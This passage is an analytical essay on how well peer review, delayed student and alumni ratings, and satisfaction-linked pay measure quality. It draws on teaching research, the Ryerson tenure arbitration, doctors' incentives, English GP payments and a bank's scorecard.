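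The researchers also calculated how much weight each measure should get to best predict gains on state tests. Most of the weight went to teachers' earlier gains on the same tests. Pupils' answers got between 5 and 25 percent, and trained adults' observations between 2 and 9 percent. Pupils' answers got more weight than observations in both subjects, and in both elementary and middle schools. Pupils see the teacher every day, which may make up for their lack of expertise, and the survey asked about specific matters such as order and challenge rather than general satisfaction.

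These results may understate how well colleagues can judge university teaching. Subject expertise gives a school observer little advantage in a lesson on fractions, which any trained adult can follow, but in an advanced physics course a colleague may be the only person in the room who could spot an error. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test at a university, with randomly assigned students, a common exam and several observers for each instructor.

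University research has mostly compared colleagues' ratings with students' ratings instead. Marsh reported that the correlation in Centra's study was only 0.20, although colleagues disagreed with one another so much that their ratings couldn't correlate strongly with anything. Earlier studies found much closer agreement between colleagues and students when colleagues rated instructors without visiting their classes. Marsh pointed out that those colleagues may have based their views on what students told them, in which case the agreement isn't evidence that either group was right.

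### Friends, rivals and chosen lessons

Colleagues have their own reasons to be generous. In a small department, an instructor who writes a harsh review of a colleague may need a favorable one from that colleague the next year. Centra found that colleagues' ratings were much more favorable than students' ratings, which were already generous. He did not attribute the whole difference to goodwill between colleagues, and teachers may well have taught better when a colleague was watching.

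Competition can instead lead colleagues to give lower ratings. Llabre and Morgan mention faculty opposition to using colleagues' ratings for merit pay, promotion and tenure. If a department has a fixed sum for raises, a reviewer who praises a rival may reduce his own raise.

Ho and Kane found only mild favoritism in Florida. On a four-point scale, administrators rated their own teachers 0.1 points higher than administrators from other schools did, and 0.2 points higher than teacher observers from elsewhere in the district did. The groups ranked the teachers in a similar order. Letting teachers choose which lessons to submit also raised the average score but preserved the ranking, which suggests that announced visits are less misleading than they seem.

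This is reassuring for research, but less so for promotion. A committee usually has to decide whether a candidate meets a standard, and nearly everyone will meet it if every reviewer is generous and every instructor has prepared a special class. The ratings in Florida also had no consequences, unlike the state evaluations in which principals rated nearly all teachers as effective.

High reliability can also reflect shared taste rather than accuracy. Two colleagues who both admire polished lectures will agree about who gives them. The Harvard physics students overestimated how much such a lecture taught them, and experienced teachers may make the same mistake. Ho and Kane found that observers who formed a good or bad impression of a teacher from the first few videos tended to keep it.

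Reformers sometimes write a preference for certain teaching methods into the evaluation criteria. In *A Department-Level Cultural Change Project*, Finkelstein, Follmer Greenhoot and colleagues want evaluation to reward faculty who adopt practices supported by research. This is reasonable because the evidence favors these methods on average, but an unusually good lecturer who uses none of them could score badly.

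Observers' scores also depend on who is in the class. In 2018, Shanyce Campbell and Matthew Ronfeldt reanalyzed the MET data and found that observers gave lower scores to teachers whose classes had many low-performing pupils, and to male teachers. The differences were similar when researchers had randomly assigned classes to teachers, so worse teaching is an unlikely explanation. The gender difference may not run in the same direction at universities, where the French students rated men more highly. But a university can't assume that replacing students with colleagues removes the bias.

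### Oregon, Southern California and TEval

The University of Oregon began its reform in 2017, after faculty raised concerns about bias and a campus study found that students rated women lower on some questions. It now judges whether teaching is professional, inclusive, engaged and research-informed. SERC's *University of Oregon* (2025), an account of the reform on a website for science educators, reports that the student survey no longer produces average scores. Evaluators consider students' comments together with peer reviews and instructors' reflections on their teaching.

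Oregon already used peer review, but faculty sometimes called the reviews "love letters" that rarely suggested improvements. In 2023 the university recommended a template that asks reviewers for specific examples under each criterion. The template should also save time, since reviewers had complained about writing long reports from scratch.

As of 2019, Oregon required a review every year for assistant professors, every two years for associate professors and every three years for full professors. Its guide estimated that each review took four to six hours. A hypothetical department with six assistant, eight associate and six full professors would need 12 reviews a year, or 48 to 72 hours of work. This workload is manageable, but it doesn't produce very reliable results for senior staff. If a single review has a reliability of 0.35, five reviews of an assistant professor by five colleagues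 have a combined reliability of 0.73, while a full professor's one review stays at 0.35. Reviewing all 20 professors four times a year would take 320 to 480 hours.

Oregon compared its old and new student surveys in the same courses taught by the same instructors. The new survey drew more written feedback, and the share of comments that were personal fell from 21 to 1.5 percent. This is good evidence for the new survey questions, but it doesn't show whether peer reviewers identify good teachers or whether teaching improved.

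In 2018 the University of Southern California stopped using student ratings in tenure and promotion decisions and moved toward peer review. No published comparison seems to show whether the university promoted better teachers after the change.

In the TEval project, the universities of Colorado Boulder, Kansas and Massachusetts Amherst developed a shared approach to evaluating teaching, with Michigan State University as research partner. Departments judge seven dimensions of teaching, including course goals, classroom climate and mentoring. For each dimension, instructors must supply evidence from at least two of three sources: students, colleagues and themselves. The project had a $2.8 million grant from the National Science Foundation, according to the KU Center for Teaching Excellence's *Negotiating the challenges of a new approach to evaluating teaching*. More than 70 departments have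 tried the approach, according to SERC's *Webinar on Transforming Teaching Evaluation*, so the grant comes to about $40,000 per department, including research.

A 2025 book by the TEval leaders presents better evaluation as a route to more effective teaching and more learning, but interviews by the Engaged Learning Collective suggest that nobody has yet checked whether it is. None of the institutions was systematically collecting data on the effects of its reform. The two or three that had begun assessing theirs mostly checked whether departments were following the new process. When asked how things were going, reformers most often said they had no idea, because departments didn't report back. The interviewer favors these reforms and argues that they need new software, and so has little reason to understate their success.

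The time reviewers had to spend was one of the most serious obstacles, more serious than the time instructors spent preparing their files. Several universities tried to reduce reviewers' work. At the University of California, Los Angeles, instructors write a short account of their teaching under each heading and attach documents only occasionally, so reviewers can check a claim instead of searching a folder.

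### Help or judgment?

Universities use peer review both to help instructors improve and to decide whom to promote. The University of Massachusetts describes the TEval approach as suitable for both, but the two purposes can conflict. An instructor who wants advice has reason to invite a colleague to the class that is going badly, but if the review will count toward tenure, she has reason to choose her best class instead. The reviewer may also keep quiet about problems if the report will go to the promotion committee.

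The best evidence that peer review improves teaching comes from schools. In an experiment at 82 English secondary schools, teachers at randomly chosen schools observed and scored one another, with no consequences for pay or jobs. Simon Burgess, Shenila Rawal and Eric Taylor reported in 2021 that pupils' exam results in mathematics and English rose by 0.07 standard deviations, and that the observers improved at least as much as the teachers they watched. But in 2017 an independent evaluation of the same experiment had found no effect on pupils' combined results, so the benefit is promising but uncertain.

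Taylor and John Tyler studied a more intensive program in Cincinnati in 2012. Each teacher had four visits during one school year, three of them from an experienced teacher from another school. Pupils taught by mid-career teachers after the evaluation scored about 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics than pupils the same teachers had taught before it, but reading scores did not change. The evaluations had some consequences for teachers, so a program can combine feedback with formal judgment, at least when the judge is an outsider. The program cost about $7,500 for each teacher evaluated.

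The case for basing promotion on visits is weaker. Washington, DC, got good results from ratings based largely on observation, but few universities would copy its dismissals and bonuses. Centra concluded that colleagues' ratings of classroom teaching were probably too unreliable for tenure decisions unless faculty spent far more time on training or visits. He thought colleagues from the same department might be better at judging course outlines, exams and other materials. A promotion committee that follows this advice can read several years of exams without visiting classes, and it draws on knowledge that students lack.

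## Do later judgments by students and alumni correct early ones?

A colleague who reads a lecturer's old exams can tell that her course was demanding, but not whether her students ever needed what they learned. The students find that out later. Suppose she makes them write a mathematical proof every week. At the end of term they are tired and worried about their grades, and they rate her harshly. Two years later, in a harder course, they discover that they can follow proofs that baffle their classmates. If the university asked them to rate her then, they might rate her much higher.

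Raghuveer Parthasarathy, a physicist at the University of Oregon, suggested evaluating courses about a year after they end, because students finishing a course have little basis for judging how well it prepared them for the next one. The Chronicle of Higher Education, which reported the idea in *What if Teaching Evaluations Happened Later?* (2018), knew of no institution that had adopted it. Parthasarathy's favorite encounter with a former student involved a shop cashier who happily discussed the topics of his course two or three years after getting a D in it. Such encounters are weak evidence, since students who still resent a course are less likely to start a conversation about it.

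### Asking again after graduation

Some researchers have asked the same students to rate a course twice. Others have compared alumni's ratings of a teacher with those of current students. This is quicker, but the two groups are different people who took the course in different years.

In *Student Ratings*, Kulik (2001) describes the strongest study to survey the same students twice, by Overall and Marsh (1980). Over a three-year period, about 1,400 students rated their courses at the end of term. They rated them again a year after graduating, which was one to four years after they finished each course. Across 100 courses, the early and late averages correlated at 0.83, and the median rating hardly changed.

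The earliest of the main comparisons of alumni with current students is Drucker and Remmers's 1951 study of instructors at Purdue University. *The Relationship Between Student and Alumni Ratings of Teachers* (Centra, 1973) examined 23 teachers. In 1989, Kenneth Feldman averaged the results of six such studies, which may include some of the others listed here.

| Study | Who gave the later ratings | Correlation with early ratings |
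|---|---|---|
| Overall and Marsh | The same students, 1 to 4 years after the course | 0.83 |
| Drucker and Remmers | Alumni of ten years | About 0.4 to 0.7, depending on the trait |
| Centra | Alumni of five years | 0.75 |
| Feldman's six studies | Alumni | 0.69 on average |

With only 23 teachers, a correlation of 0.75 has a confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.89. But the results broadly agree, and they suggest that students rarely come to admire teachers they resented at first. If ratings follow bell curves and correlate at 0.83, only about 4 percent of the courses in the bottom fifth at the end of term would be above the median later, which is fewer than one of the 20 lowest-rated courses in Overall and Marsh's 100. If the correlation were 0.69, the share would be about 11 percent.

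Alumni agree with current students about as well as one class of current students agrees with another. Marsh and Hocevar (1991), in *Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness*, cite research in which ratings of the same instructor teaching the same course on two occasions correlated at 0.72. The alumni figures come from other studies, so the comparison is rough, but the years since graduation seem to change the ranking of teachers very little.

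### Lasting accuracy or lasting bias?

Many reviewers conclude that the early ratings were sound. Benton and Cashin argue in *Student Ratings of Teaching* that the correlations contradict the conventional wisdom that students appreciate teaching only after they graduate. In *Identifying Exemplary Teachers and Teaching*, Feldman (2007) calls it "untrue" that students need several years' distance to judge accurately. He explains that he uses the word because the research reviews contained no evidence for this view, which is weaker than finding evidence against it.

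A high correlation could also mean that the same bias persists years later. A student who enjoyed a lecturer's jokes, or was grateful for a generous grade, may still like that lecturer long after forgetting the course.

A study that only compares early ratings with late ones can't show whether either measures teaching quality. At two invented universities, Ashford and Brookfield, early and late ratings correlate at 0.83, because 83 percent of the variation between courses in both sets of ratings comes from one lasting source and the rest comes from passing moods. That source is teaching quality at Ashford and the lecturers' charm, which is unrelated to quality, at Brookfield. Ratings therefore correlate with quality at 0.91 at Ashford and at zero at Brookfield.

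In Overall and Marsh's project, one student's early and late ratings of a class typically correlated at 0.59, whereas the ratings of two students in the same class correlate at only 0.2 to 0.3. Some of what lasts in the ratings is therefore personal to the student. Averaging over a class removes many of these personal differences, but not a bias that most of the class shares, such as a liking for easy grades.

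Comparing alumni with current students avoids the problem of people repeating their own earlier opinions. But a lecturer's charm can influence both groups, and both may know the lecturer's reputation.

Researchers would need an outside measure of learning to separate accuracy from bias. They could collect ratings at the end of a course and again two years later, then check which set better predicted students' results in later courses. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The studies at the Air Force Academy and Bocconi used results in later courses, but their only ratings were from the end of the course, and these were lower for teachers whose students did better later. Kornell and Hausman's 2016 review, *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, suggests that some kinds of difficulty lower ratings while improving learning. If so, a delay should help most in courses with those kinds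 of difficulty.

Stability alone says little about how such a test would turn out. If early ratings correlate with learning at e, and with late ratings at s, then the correlation between late ratings and learning must lie in the range

e × s ± √((1 − e²)(1 − s²))

If early ratings correlate with learning at 0.1, the most that Uttl and colleagues' estimate allows, and with late ratings at 0.83, as Overall and Marsh found, late ratings could correlate with learning at anything from −0.47 to 0.64. The ends of that range are unlikely, because some of the difference between early and late ratings is chance. Still, late ratings could be a much better measure of learning than early ones, or a worse one, without contradicting Overall and Marsh's result.

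### Opinions that did change

In one business master's program, time changed what students valued. James G. Martin Center's *Evaluating Student-Faculty Evaluations* describes a nine-year study of surveys that students completed at the end of each course, at the end of the program and as alumni. At the end of a course, satisfaction depended mainly on the instructor's performance, and the course's relevance to a career made no significant difference. Among alumni, relevance was 58 percent more influential than the instructor. (The article also reports a "56 percent chance" that students thought relevance didn't matter at all, which looks like a misread p-value.)

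The data set was small, and the researchers couldn't match individuals' answers as students with their answers as alumni. If the result holds elsewhere, delayed ratings are less suitable for judging instructors. A lecturer assigned to teach financial accounting would gain relative to one who teaches economic history, however well each taught. The result would be more useful for planning a curriculum.

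The study also suggests a way to avoid waiting. Students apparently recognized at the time which courses would be relevant to their careers, but didn't yet value that relevance. A university could ask about relevance at the end of the course and decide for itself how much the answer should count.

Person's *Long-Term Evaluation of Bibliographic Instruction* followed a semester-long library skills course for six years and found that students, who already valued the course highly, often valued it more later. This seems plausible, because students need to find sources for nearly every later essay. But a rise for one course can't show that delay improves comparisons between teachers. If former students come to think better of all their courses, every score may rise without changing how the teachers rank.

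### Waiting until there is something to see

Students don't learn more about the quality of a course just because time passes. A graduate who never uses statistics knows no more about how well she was taught it after ten years than after one, and she remembers less of the teaching. A classmate who takes econometrics the next term may find out within weeks how well the statistics course prepared her.

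A medical study shows how later outcomes can change people's satisfaction with a service. In 2001 Jeffrey Jackson and colleagues reported on 500 adults who came to a walk-in clinic with a physical symptom. Just after the visit, 52 percent were fully satisfied, compared with 59 percent two weeks later and 63 percent after three months. At first, patients were more satisfied if the doctor had explained the likely cause of the symptom and how long it would last. Later, satisfaction also depended on whether the symptom had improved.

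The later ratings used information that patients didn't have when they left the clinic. But many symptoms clear up without treatment, so some patients were probably crediting the doctor for a recovery that would have happened anyway. Because an outcome alone doesn't show what caused it, PROMs need a predicted outcome for similar patients as well as a follow-up questionnaire.

Patients who answer HCAHPS late, by contrast, tend to be less positive. Late and early respondents are different people, so this doesn't mean that patients grow more critical with time. Only a survey that asks the same patients twice, or randomly assigns when patients are surveyed, can separate the effect of time from that of who answers.

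Companies can time customer surveys to suit the product. In one study, J.D. Power, a market research firm, asks car buyers about problems in the first 90 days. In another, it asks the original owners of three-year-old cars about problems in the past 12 months. A gearbox that fails in the third year appears only in the later study. For a call center, the right delay may be a week. If an agent promises a caller a refund within five days, the caller can't know when she hangs up whether her problem is solved. She can know by the seventh day, and waiting another six months would only make her more likely to forget the call.

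For a course, the first visible consequence is often the final grade. Peter Cohen's 1981 analysis of 41 studies of common exams, *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, found that ratings tracked exam results more closely when students already knew their final grades. This could mean that students judge a course better once they know how much they learned. They might also simply be rewarding teachers for good grades and blaming them for bad ones, and that too would raise the correlation. The finding is tentative in any case. According to Kulik, Cohen tested 20 features of the studies, so he could expect about one of them to look significant by chance, and many of the studies were small. A better test would randomly assign students to rate a course just before or just after they see their grades. (Some AI researchers have tried a similar idea, showing people the simulated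 outcome of a model's advice before they rate it.)

A letter in Physics Today's *Time the revelator* proposes questions that only former students can answer, such as whether they have gone back to their notes for another course or a job, or used a technique from the class to solve a different problem. Because these are experience items, the answers should depend less on lingering affection for the lecturer than a late rating would. The questions still favor subjects that people use at work, so a fair comparison would have to be between instructors of the same course.

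### The costs of a late answer

Former students are hard to reach. The philosopher Michael Scriven, whom Kulik quotes, called alumni surveys "essentially useless" for evaluating teachers, partly because of their extremely low response rates. Benton and Cashin give a reliability of 0.78 for average ratings from 10 to 14 students, which implies about 0.23 for a single student. If 24 members of a class of 40 answer at the end of term and 4 answer three years later, the reliability of the average rating falls from 0.88 to 0.54, by the formula for averaging independent judgments.

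The few alumni who answer a survey may not be typical of their class. A survey of graduates leaves out students who dropped out, including any who left because of the course being rated. Alumni with good jobs may be more likely to reply, and to think well of the teachers who helped them. Suppose graduates who found work in their field rate a lecturer half a point higher than those who didn't. If 80 percent of one year's class find such work but only 60 percent of the next year's do, because of a recession, her average falls by 0.1 points although her teaching is the same. A university could adjust for this, but it would need to know what had happened to the graduates who didn't reply.

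Memory is another difficulty. When a participant in a discussion at the University of North Carolina suggested inviting students to evaluate a course again a year or so later, a student told The Daily Tar Heel (2018) that it was best to answer immediately, while everything was fresh. A graduate student who taught there said it had sometimes taken him years to see a course's true value. Both may be right, because they may be thinking of different questions. After three years, former students can say whether they still use what a lecturer taught, but few can remember how quickly she returned their essays.

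At Aalto University's School of Business in Finland, students give feedback at the end of every course, and graduates receive surveys when they finish and again one, three and five years later, according to the university's *Student feedback and surveys after graduation*. Graduate surveys like these are probably better for judging programs than individual lecturers, because graduates can judge a whole degree without remembering each lecturer separately.

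Scriven also objected that alumni describe the "ancestors" of today's teaching. However, Marsh and Hocevar followed 195 teachers at an American university through 13 years and 6,024 classes and found almost no change in their average ratings, whether they had started with little experience or a lot. Some teachers may have improved while others got worse, but old ratings were not out of date in general.

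The Physics Today letter argues that late results would still arrive in time for tenure, since the decision comes in a professor's seventh year. How many arrive in time depends on the delay. A professor who starts in fall 2026 would come up for tenure in fall 2032. With a one-year delay, the committee could use ratings from five of her six years of teaching. If she teaches second-year students and the university waits until a year after they graduate, the committee could use ratings from only the first three. A lecturer on a one-year contract would have to apply for renewal before any of her former students had been asked for ratings.

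## What happened when scores were taken out of promotion and pay?

Even if a university waits two years before asking students for a rating, a lecturer's career still depends on what they think of her. A university can also stop using ratings to decide careers, as Ryerson University in Toronto had to do in 2018 after a 15-year dispute with its faculty union.

### The Ryerson case

Ryerson, now called Toronto Metropolitan University, asked students to fill in a Faculty Course Survey for each course. Question 15 asked whether "Overall the faculty member was effective." The university compared each instructor's average with the averages for the department and the whole university, and committees used the results when deciding on promotion and tenure.

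The union first challenged this in contract talks in 2003. *The end of student questionnaires?*, an article from CAUT, Canada's national association of university teachers, describes a joint committee, a pilot project, formal grievances in 2009 and 2015, and a failed mediation. In April 2018 the two sides argued their case before an arbitrator, William Kaplan. *Student Evaluations In Promotion And Tenure* (2019), an article from the law firm Stewart McKelvey, says this was an interest arbitration, in which both sides let the arbitrator write the disputed terms of their contract. Kaplan was therefore deciding what the rule should be rather than whether Ryerson had broken one.

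The university argued that ratings alone never decided a tenure case, and that committees investigated the concerns that ratings raised. It also wanted to change its methods gradually and without outside direction.

The union's two experts were Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked with Boring and Ottoboni on the French ratings, and Richard Freishtat, who directed Berkeley's teaching center. They presented research showing that ratings depend on an instructor's race, gender, accent, age and attractiveness, as well as on class size, subject and expected grades, and Ryerson contested little of it.

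Stark also objected to averaging scores, according to AUNBT's *Student Opinion Surveys* (2019), a briefing from a New Brunswick faculty union. "Agree" and "strongly agree" have an order, but the distance between them has no fixed size, so he argued that averaging their numeric codes makes no more sense than averaging postal codes. The comparison goes too far, because postal codes don't rank anything, and a class that mostly strongly agrees does differ from one that mostly disagrees. But an average can hide how divided a class is. If ten students all choose the middle of a five-point scale, the average is 3. It is also 3 if five choose the top and five the bottom, although that instructor has five very unhappy students.

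Kaplan accepted the experts' evidence. In his award of June 28, 2018, he wrote that averages "establish nothing relevant or useful about teaching effectiveness." He ordered the following changes:

- Committees could no longer use the survey to measure teaching effectiveness for promotion or tenure.
- Letters would replace numbers on the answer scale, and Question 15 would go.
- Reports would show how many students chose each answer, along with the response rate.
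- Everyone who evaluates faculty would learn about the biases in student ratings.
- Instructors who did not yet have tenure would return to paper surveys, except in online courses, until the two sides agreed on a substitute.
- A joint committee would review the questions and the way the university ran the survey.

Kaplan let the survey stay in tenure files because he thought it gave useful information about students' experience. StFXAUT's *Student Evaluations* (2018), a union bulletin from St. Francis Xavier University, quotes his concession that it is "probably impossible to precisely measure teaching effectiveness." He did not think this difficulty excused relying too much on ratings. He preferred teaching dossiers and classroom visits by colleagues, although there is also little evidence that these identify good university teachers.

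### Experience or effectiveness?

The distinction between students' experience and teaching effectiveness proved hard to apply. In Toronto Metropolitan University's *Arbitration award concerning Faculty Course Survey* (2018), the administration told committees that they could still use the results to assess seven aspects of teaching, including whether the instructor communicated ideas effectively through examples and whether assignments improved students' understanding. A committee that learns that most of a class found the examples useless will probably conclude that the teaching was poor, even if the report calls their responses "student experience." The administration acknowledged that the union interpreted the award differently.

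Switching to letters doesn't prevent averaging, since anyone can count an A as 5 and a B as 4. Showing the full spread of answers doesn't remove bias either. If ten students in a class of 40 give an instructor a B instead of an A because of her accent, the chart will show ten more B's.

The union's president was disappointed that the survey continued at all, Kirkwood (2018) reported in *Despite ruling, faculty course surveys will still be handed out*. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the next contract fully implemented only two of the six directives, the ban on measuring effectiveness and the restriction on online surveys.

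Toronto Metropolitan University later went well beyond the award, announcing in *Faculty/Course Survey (FCS) for Faculty Members in Fall 2022* (2022) that it would drop nine of the remaining 14 questions. The other five asked whether students received feedback before the deadline for dropping the course, whether the handouts contained the necessary information, whether the instructor treated students fairly and was available for consultation, and whether the class met on time. After another arbitration by Kaplan, the university's *Toronto Metropolitan Faculty Association (TFA) Collective Agreement* (2024) confirmed the five-question version and renamed it the Course Operations Survey.

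Most of these items ask about students' own experience, which students are well placed to report, but they don't remove bias. In the American online course, an assistant's supposed gender affected even the ratings for promptness, so an instructor's gender could also affect answers about timely feedback.

Sakinofsky, a professor of human resources at Ryerson, explained in *Limiting Use of Student Evaluations in Contracts* that these five questions were kept because the employer needed to know whether instructors were punctual, kept office hours and met their other contractual duties. But Toronto Metropolitan University's *Course Operations Survey (formerly Faculty/Course Survey)*, which gives the arrangements for winter 2026, states that only instructors receive their reports. A department head will therefore have to find out some other way if an instructor often cancels class.

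### Did the ratings return informally?

Scores can affect a decision even when no rule gives them weight. Lorinc, writing for CAUT, notes that hiring and promotion committees can start treating the scores as an unofficial data point. At Toronto Metropolitan, candidates for tenure may include their survey results in their dossiers, and committees must not hold it against those who don't. That rule is difficult to enforce, because if eight of ten candidates attach excellent results, committee members may well wonder why the other two left theirs out.

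The rule for contract lecturers is stricter, because hiring committees may not penalize applicants for leaving the results out or give them extra points for including them. These lecturers have the most to lose from bad ratings. Their union told Kirkwood that Ryerson had used the surveys as an excuse not to rehire people. However, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Unit 2 Briefing Note 2024 2027*, the latest contract for continuing-education lecturers added a reference to the survey to their selection criteria, so the survey still has some place in hiring.

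No one seems to have published an evaluation of the change, so it is unclear whether instructors graded more strictly or assigned more work after 2018, or whether committees granted tenure to different people. The university could still study the first question by comparing grades in the same courses with those at another Ontario university that kept its ratings. The pandemic would complicate the comparison, because teaching moved online less than two years after the award. The university can't use ratings instead, because it deleted most of the questions.

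The closest evidence comes from a university that increased the pressure on professors to earn tenure. Keng (2018), in *Tenure system and its impact on grading leniency, teaching effectiveness and student effort*, studied a public university in Taiwan where assistant professors appointed before fall 2005 had no deadline for earning tenure, while later ones did. Student ratings counted toward tenure. Professors with a deadline graded more leniently, and their students were 15 percent less likely to fail but did 0.32 standard deviations worse in later courses.

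The result suggests that career pressure can damage teaching, but it doesn't show how much of the damage is due to ratings. A tenure deadline also pushes professors to publish, which leaves less time for students, and they would still face that pressure if ratings were taken out of the tenure decision.

Tenure reduces the pressure to please students, but its effect on ratings appears to be small. At the University of Colorado Boulder, professors' ratings fell slightly after they received tenure and stayed lower, mostly among those with above-average ratings. At the University of California, San Diego, ratings did not change significantly. Neither result shows whether students learned more or less.

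### A different outcome at Memorial

Two years before Kaplan's award, a panel at Memorial University of Newfoundland upheld the university's decision to deny a professor tenure. The faculty association had challenged the decision and hired Stark, who wrote a report very similar to the one for Ryerson, but the panel refused to admit it.

The reason was the contract, which allowed candidates to include course evaluations, as this professor had voluntarily done. A sample guide to teaching dossiers, attached to the contract, acknowledged that student ratings have limitations but treated them as evidence of students' impressions of the workload and the instructor. The panel concluded that Stark's evidence was neither relevant nor necessary. The award is unpublished, and this account comes from Stewart McKelvey, the firm that represented the university.

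The two cases don't conflict on the quality of student ratings, because Memorial's panel had to apply a contract that permitted ratings, while Kaplan could change the contract before him. Statistical evidence helps a union most when the rules can be negotiated.

Contract wording also mattered at the University of Ottawa. In July 2017 an arbitrator barred the university from using data from its new online evaluations in decisions about full-time professors' careers, according to the *Collective Agreement* page of their union, APUO. But in 2020 part-time professors there lost a challenge to a system that awarded them seniority points partly based on student evaluations. Profit explains in *Trends in tenure and promotion for unionized employers* that the arbitrator found enough procedural safeguards in their contract.

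Other universities changed their rules without a ruling of their own. Faculty at Western University in Ontario ratified a contract in November 2018 that excludes student questionnaires from the evaluation of teaching performance. At the University of Lethbridge, new members of hiring and tenure committees receive Kaplan's award as training material. The faculty association's president told Lorinc that this "really changed the culture," though that is one union leader's impression.

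### Patient satisfaction and doctors' pay

American doctors can lose income over satisfaction scores too, separately from the Medicare payments that depend on their hospital's results. The amounts are usually modest. In 2022 Rachel Reid and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that incentives for quality and cost averaged 9 percent of primary care doctors' pay and 5 percent of specialists' at 31 physician organizations belonging to 22 health systems. Patient satisfaction was only one of the measures behind these incentives. For a primary care doctor earning $280,000, 9 percent is about $25,000, and if satisfaction counted for a third of that, about $8,400 would depend on it.

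Even a small payment for high satisfaction scores may affect care if doctors can raise their scores by prescribing. Kathryn Martinez and colleagues (2018) studied about 8,400 online consultations for coughs, colds and similar infections, most of which antibiotics don't help. Patients gave the doctor five stars in 91 percent of consultations that ended with an antibiotic, 86 percent that ended with another drug, and 73 percent that ended with no prescription. Sicker patients may have been more likely both to get a drug and to be grateful, but a doctor who saw these figures would have reason to think that prescribing leads to higher ratings.

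Some doctors say this pressure has changed how they practice. In a survey by Aleksandra Zgierska and colleagues (2014), 59 percent of respondents said their pay depended on satisfaction ratings, and 20 percent said their employment had been threatened over the results. Almost half believed the pressure for better scores led to inappropriate care, such as unnecessary antibiotics, opioids and tests. Only 155 doctors answered, about 4 percent of the state medical society's members, and angry doctors were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is not a reliable guide to how many doctors feel strong pressure.

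Some evidence also favors these incentives. Hector Rodriguez and colleagues (2009) tracked patient surveys for 1,444 primary care doctors in 25 California medical groups from 2003 to 2006. Groups whose bonuses put more emphasis on clinical quality and patient experience improved more in coordinating care and in how office staff dealt with patients. Patients' ratings of doctors' communication tended to decline where bonuses emphasized productivity. But the groups chose their own bonuses, so good management may explain both the emphasis on quality and the improvement.

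No American health system seems to have published what happened after it removed or reduced satisfaction-linked pay. The California study is a reason for caution, because an employer that drops satisfaction scores from bonuses may end up paying mostly for the number of patients seen.

### Paying English GPs for easier appointments

England's National Health Service tied part of general practitioners' (GPs') income to patients' survey answers and later stopped. The payments grew out of a government target that patients should be able to see a GP within 48 hours. Some practices met the target by refusing to book appointments further ahead, so patients who wanted to come the following week had to call again nearer the time. In 2005 a voter confronted Prime Minister Tony Blair about this on television, and he seemed surprised.

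By 2009 the bonus scheme in the GP contract used two questions from a national patient survey. One asked whether patients could see a GP within two working days, and the other whether they could book more than two days ahead. A practice could no longer collect the full bonus by sacrificing one for the other. For the question on fast access, practices earned points according to

points = 23.5 × (score − 70)/20

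for scores between 70 and 90 percent. A practice that scored 80 percent earned 11.75 points, worth about £1,500 to a practice of average size. Advance booking carried up to 35 points, so the two questions together were worth up to roughly £7,400.

Many GPs complained that low response rates made the payments unfair. Martin Roland and colleagues (2009) examined 2.2 million responses (a 38 percent response rate) and found little support for this. Practices with low response rates did not get systematically worse scores on the two questions, and the average reliability of practices' scores was above 0.9 on both. But they also found that a 2009 change to the payment formula had increased the effect of chance on practices' income. Under the formula above, a practice that scored 76 instead of 80 by chance would lose about £600.

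The government ended both payments in April 2011 and moved the money to other parts of the bonus scheme. It had dropped the 48-hour target the year before, saying the target had no clinical justification. Unreliable data was therefore not the main reason for ending the payments.

Patients reported worse access after the payments ended, but it isn't clear that ending them was the cause. The share of patients who described their experience of making an appointment as good fell from about 79 percent in 2011–12 to about 73 percent in 2017. Over the same period, demand was also rising and practices were short of doctors. Every practice in England lost the payments at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The survey's questions on access also changed in 2011, so later results can't be compared directly with those from earlier years.

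A later change to the same bonus scheme provides better evidence about removing rewards, although it concerned clinical records rather than satisfaction. In 2014 the scheme stopped paying for 12 clinical indicators and kept paying for others. Mark Minchin and colleagues (2018) found that recorded performance fell immediately on all 12 and changed little on six that the scheme still paid for. Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62 percentage points, probably in large part because doctors stopped recording advice that they still gave or had never given. But thyroid tests for patients who needed them also fell, by 12 points, and laboratories record those tests automatically, so some real care had depended on the payments.

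### When a bank dropped its scorecard

Service firms rarely publish such results, and no retailer, carmaker or call center seems to have compared its service before and after removing satisfaction scores from staff pay. The best-documented case comes from Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer (2003), who studied a large bank that based branch managers' bonuses on a scorecard that included customer satisfaction and financial results. Supervisors decided how much each measure counted. They put most of the weight on financial results, changed the criteria from one quarter to the next, and ignored some measures that predicted future profits. Branch managers complained of favoritism, and the bank eventually replaced the scorecard with commissions on revenue.

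Taking scores out of promotion and pay removed any reason to plead for good ratings, but it gave managers a stronger reason to sell. Pressure to sell can do serious harm. At Wells Fargo, employees who had to meet aggressive sales targets may have opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. After the scandal broke in 2016, the bank abolished the targets and tied branch employees' bonuses partly to customers' experience, using satisfaction-linked pay to remedy a worse incentive.

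### Can poor performers hide?

Critics of Kaplan's award feared that it would protect bad teachers. A reader of Times Higher Education's *‘Tide turning’ against using student evaluations to rate staff* (2018) warned that "useless but unsackable" teachers would multiply without ratings, because academics at the reader's university asked friends to review them. Another reader, commenting on Farr's *Arbitration decision on student evaluations of teaching applauded by faculty* (2018), asked for evidence that colleagues' visits or dossiers were more valid than ratings by students who had attended for a whole term. A third critic pointed out that a biased measure can still contain information.

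The last point is correct, but how much protection the university loses depends on how closely ratings track teaching quality. Suppose it has 1,000 instructors and investigates the 50 with the lowest ratings, in line with Ryerson's argument that ratings can flag problems. If ratings and teaching quality follow bell curves and correlate at 0.45, the older estimate from common exams, about 11 of those 50 will be among the 50 worst teachers. If the correlation is 0.1, the upper limit of Uttl and colleagues' estimate, only about 4 will be, compared with 2 or 3 if the university picked names at random. If the newer estimate is right, counting the ratings would have done little to identify bad teachers.

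Ratings are a better safeguard against other failings. Students know whether an instructor insults them or misses classes, and they may have no other safe way to report it. Under Toronto Metropolitan's present rules, only the instructor sees students' answers, including those about missed classes. The university could let department heads see the answers about missed classes while keeping opinions about the teaching private.

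In England, the national patient survey continued after GP practices stopped being paid for their scores. The health service went on publishing each practice's results, so patients could still compare practices. Practices also had less reason to influence the answers, since a bad score no longer cost them money. Year after year, the survey recorded a decline in patients' experience of making appointments, which is some evidence that satisfaction scores can stay informative when pay doesn't depend on them.

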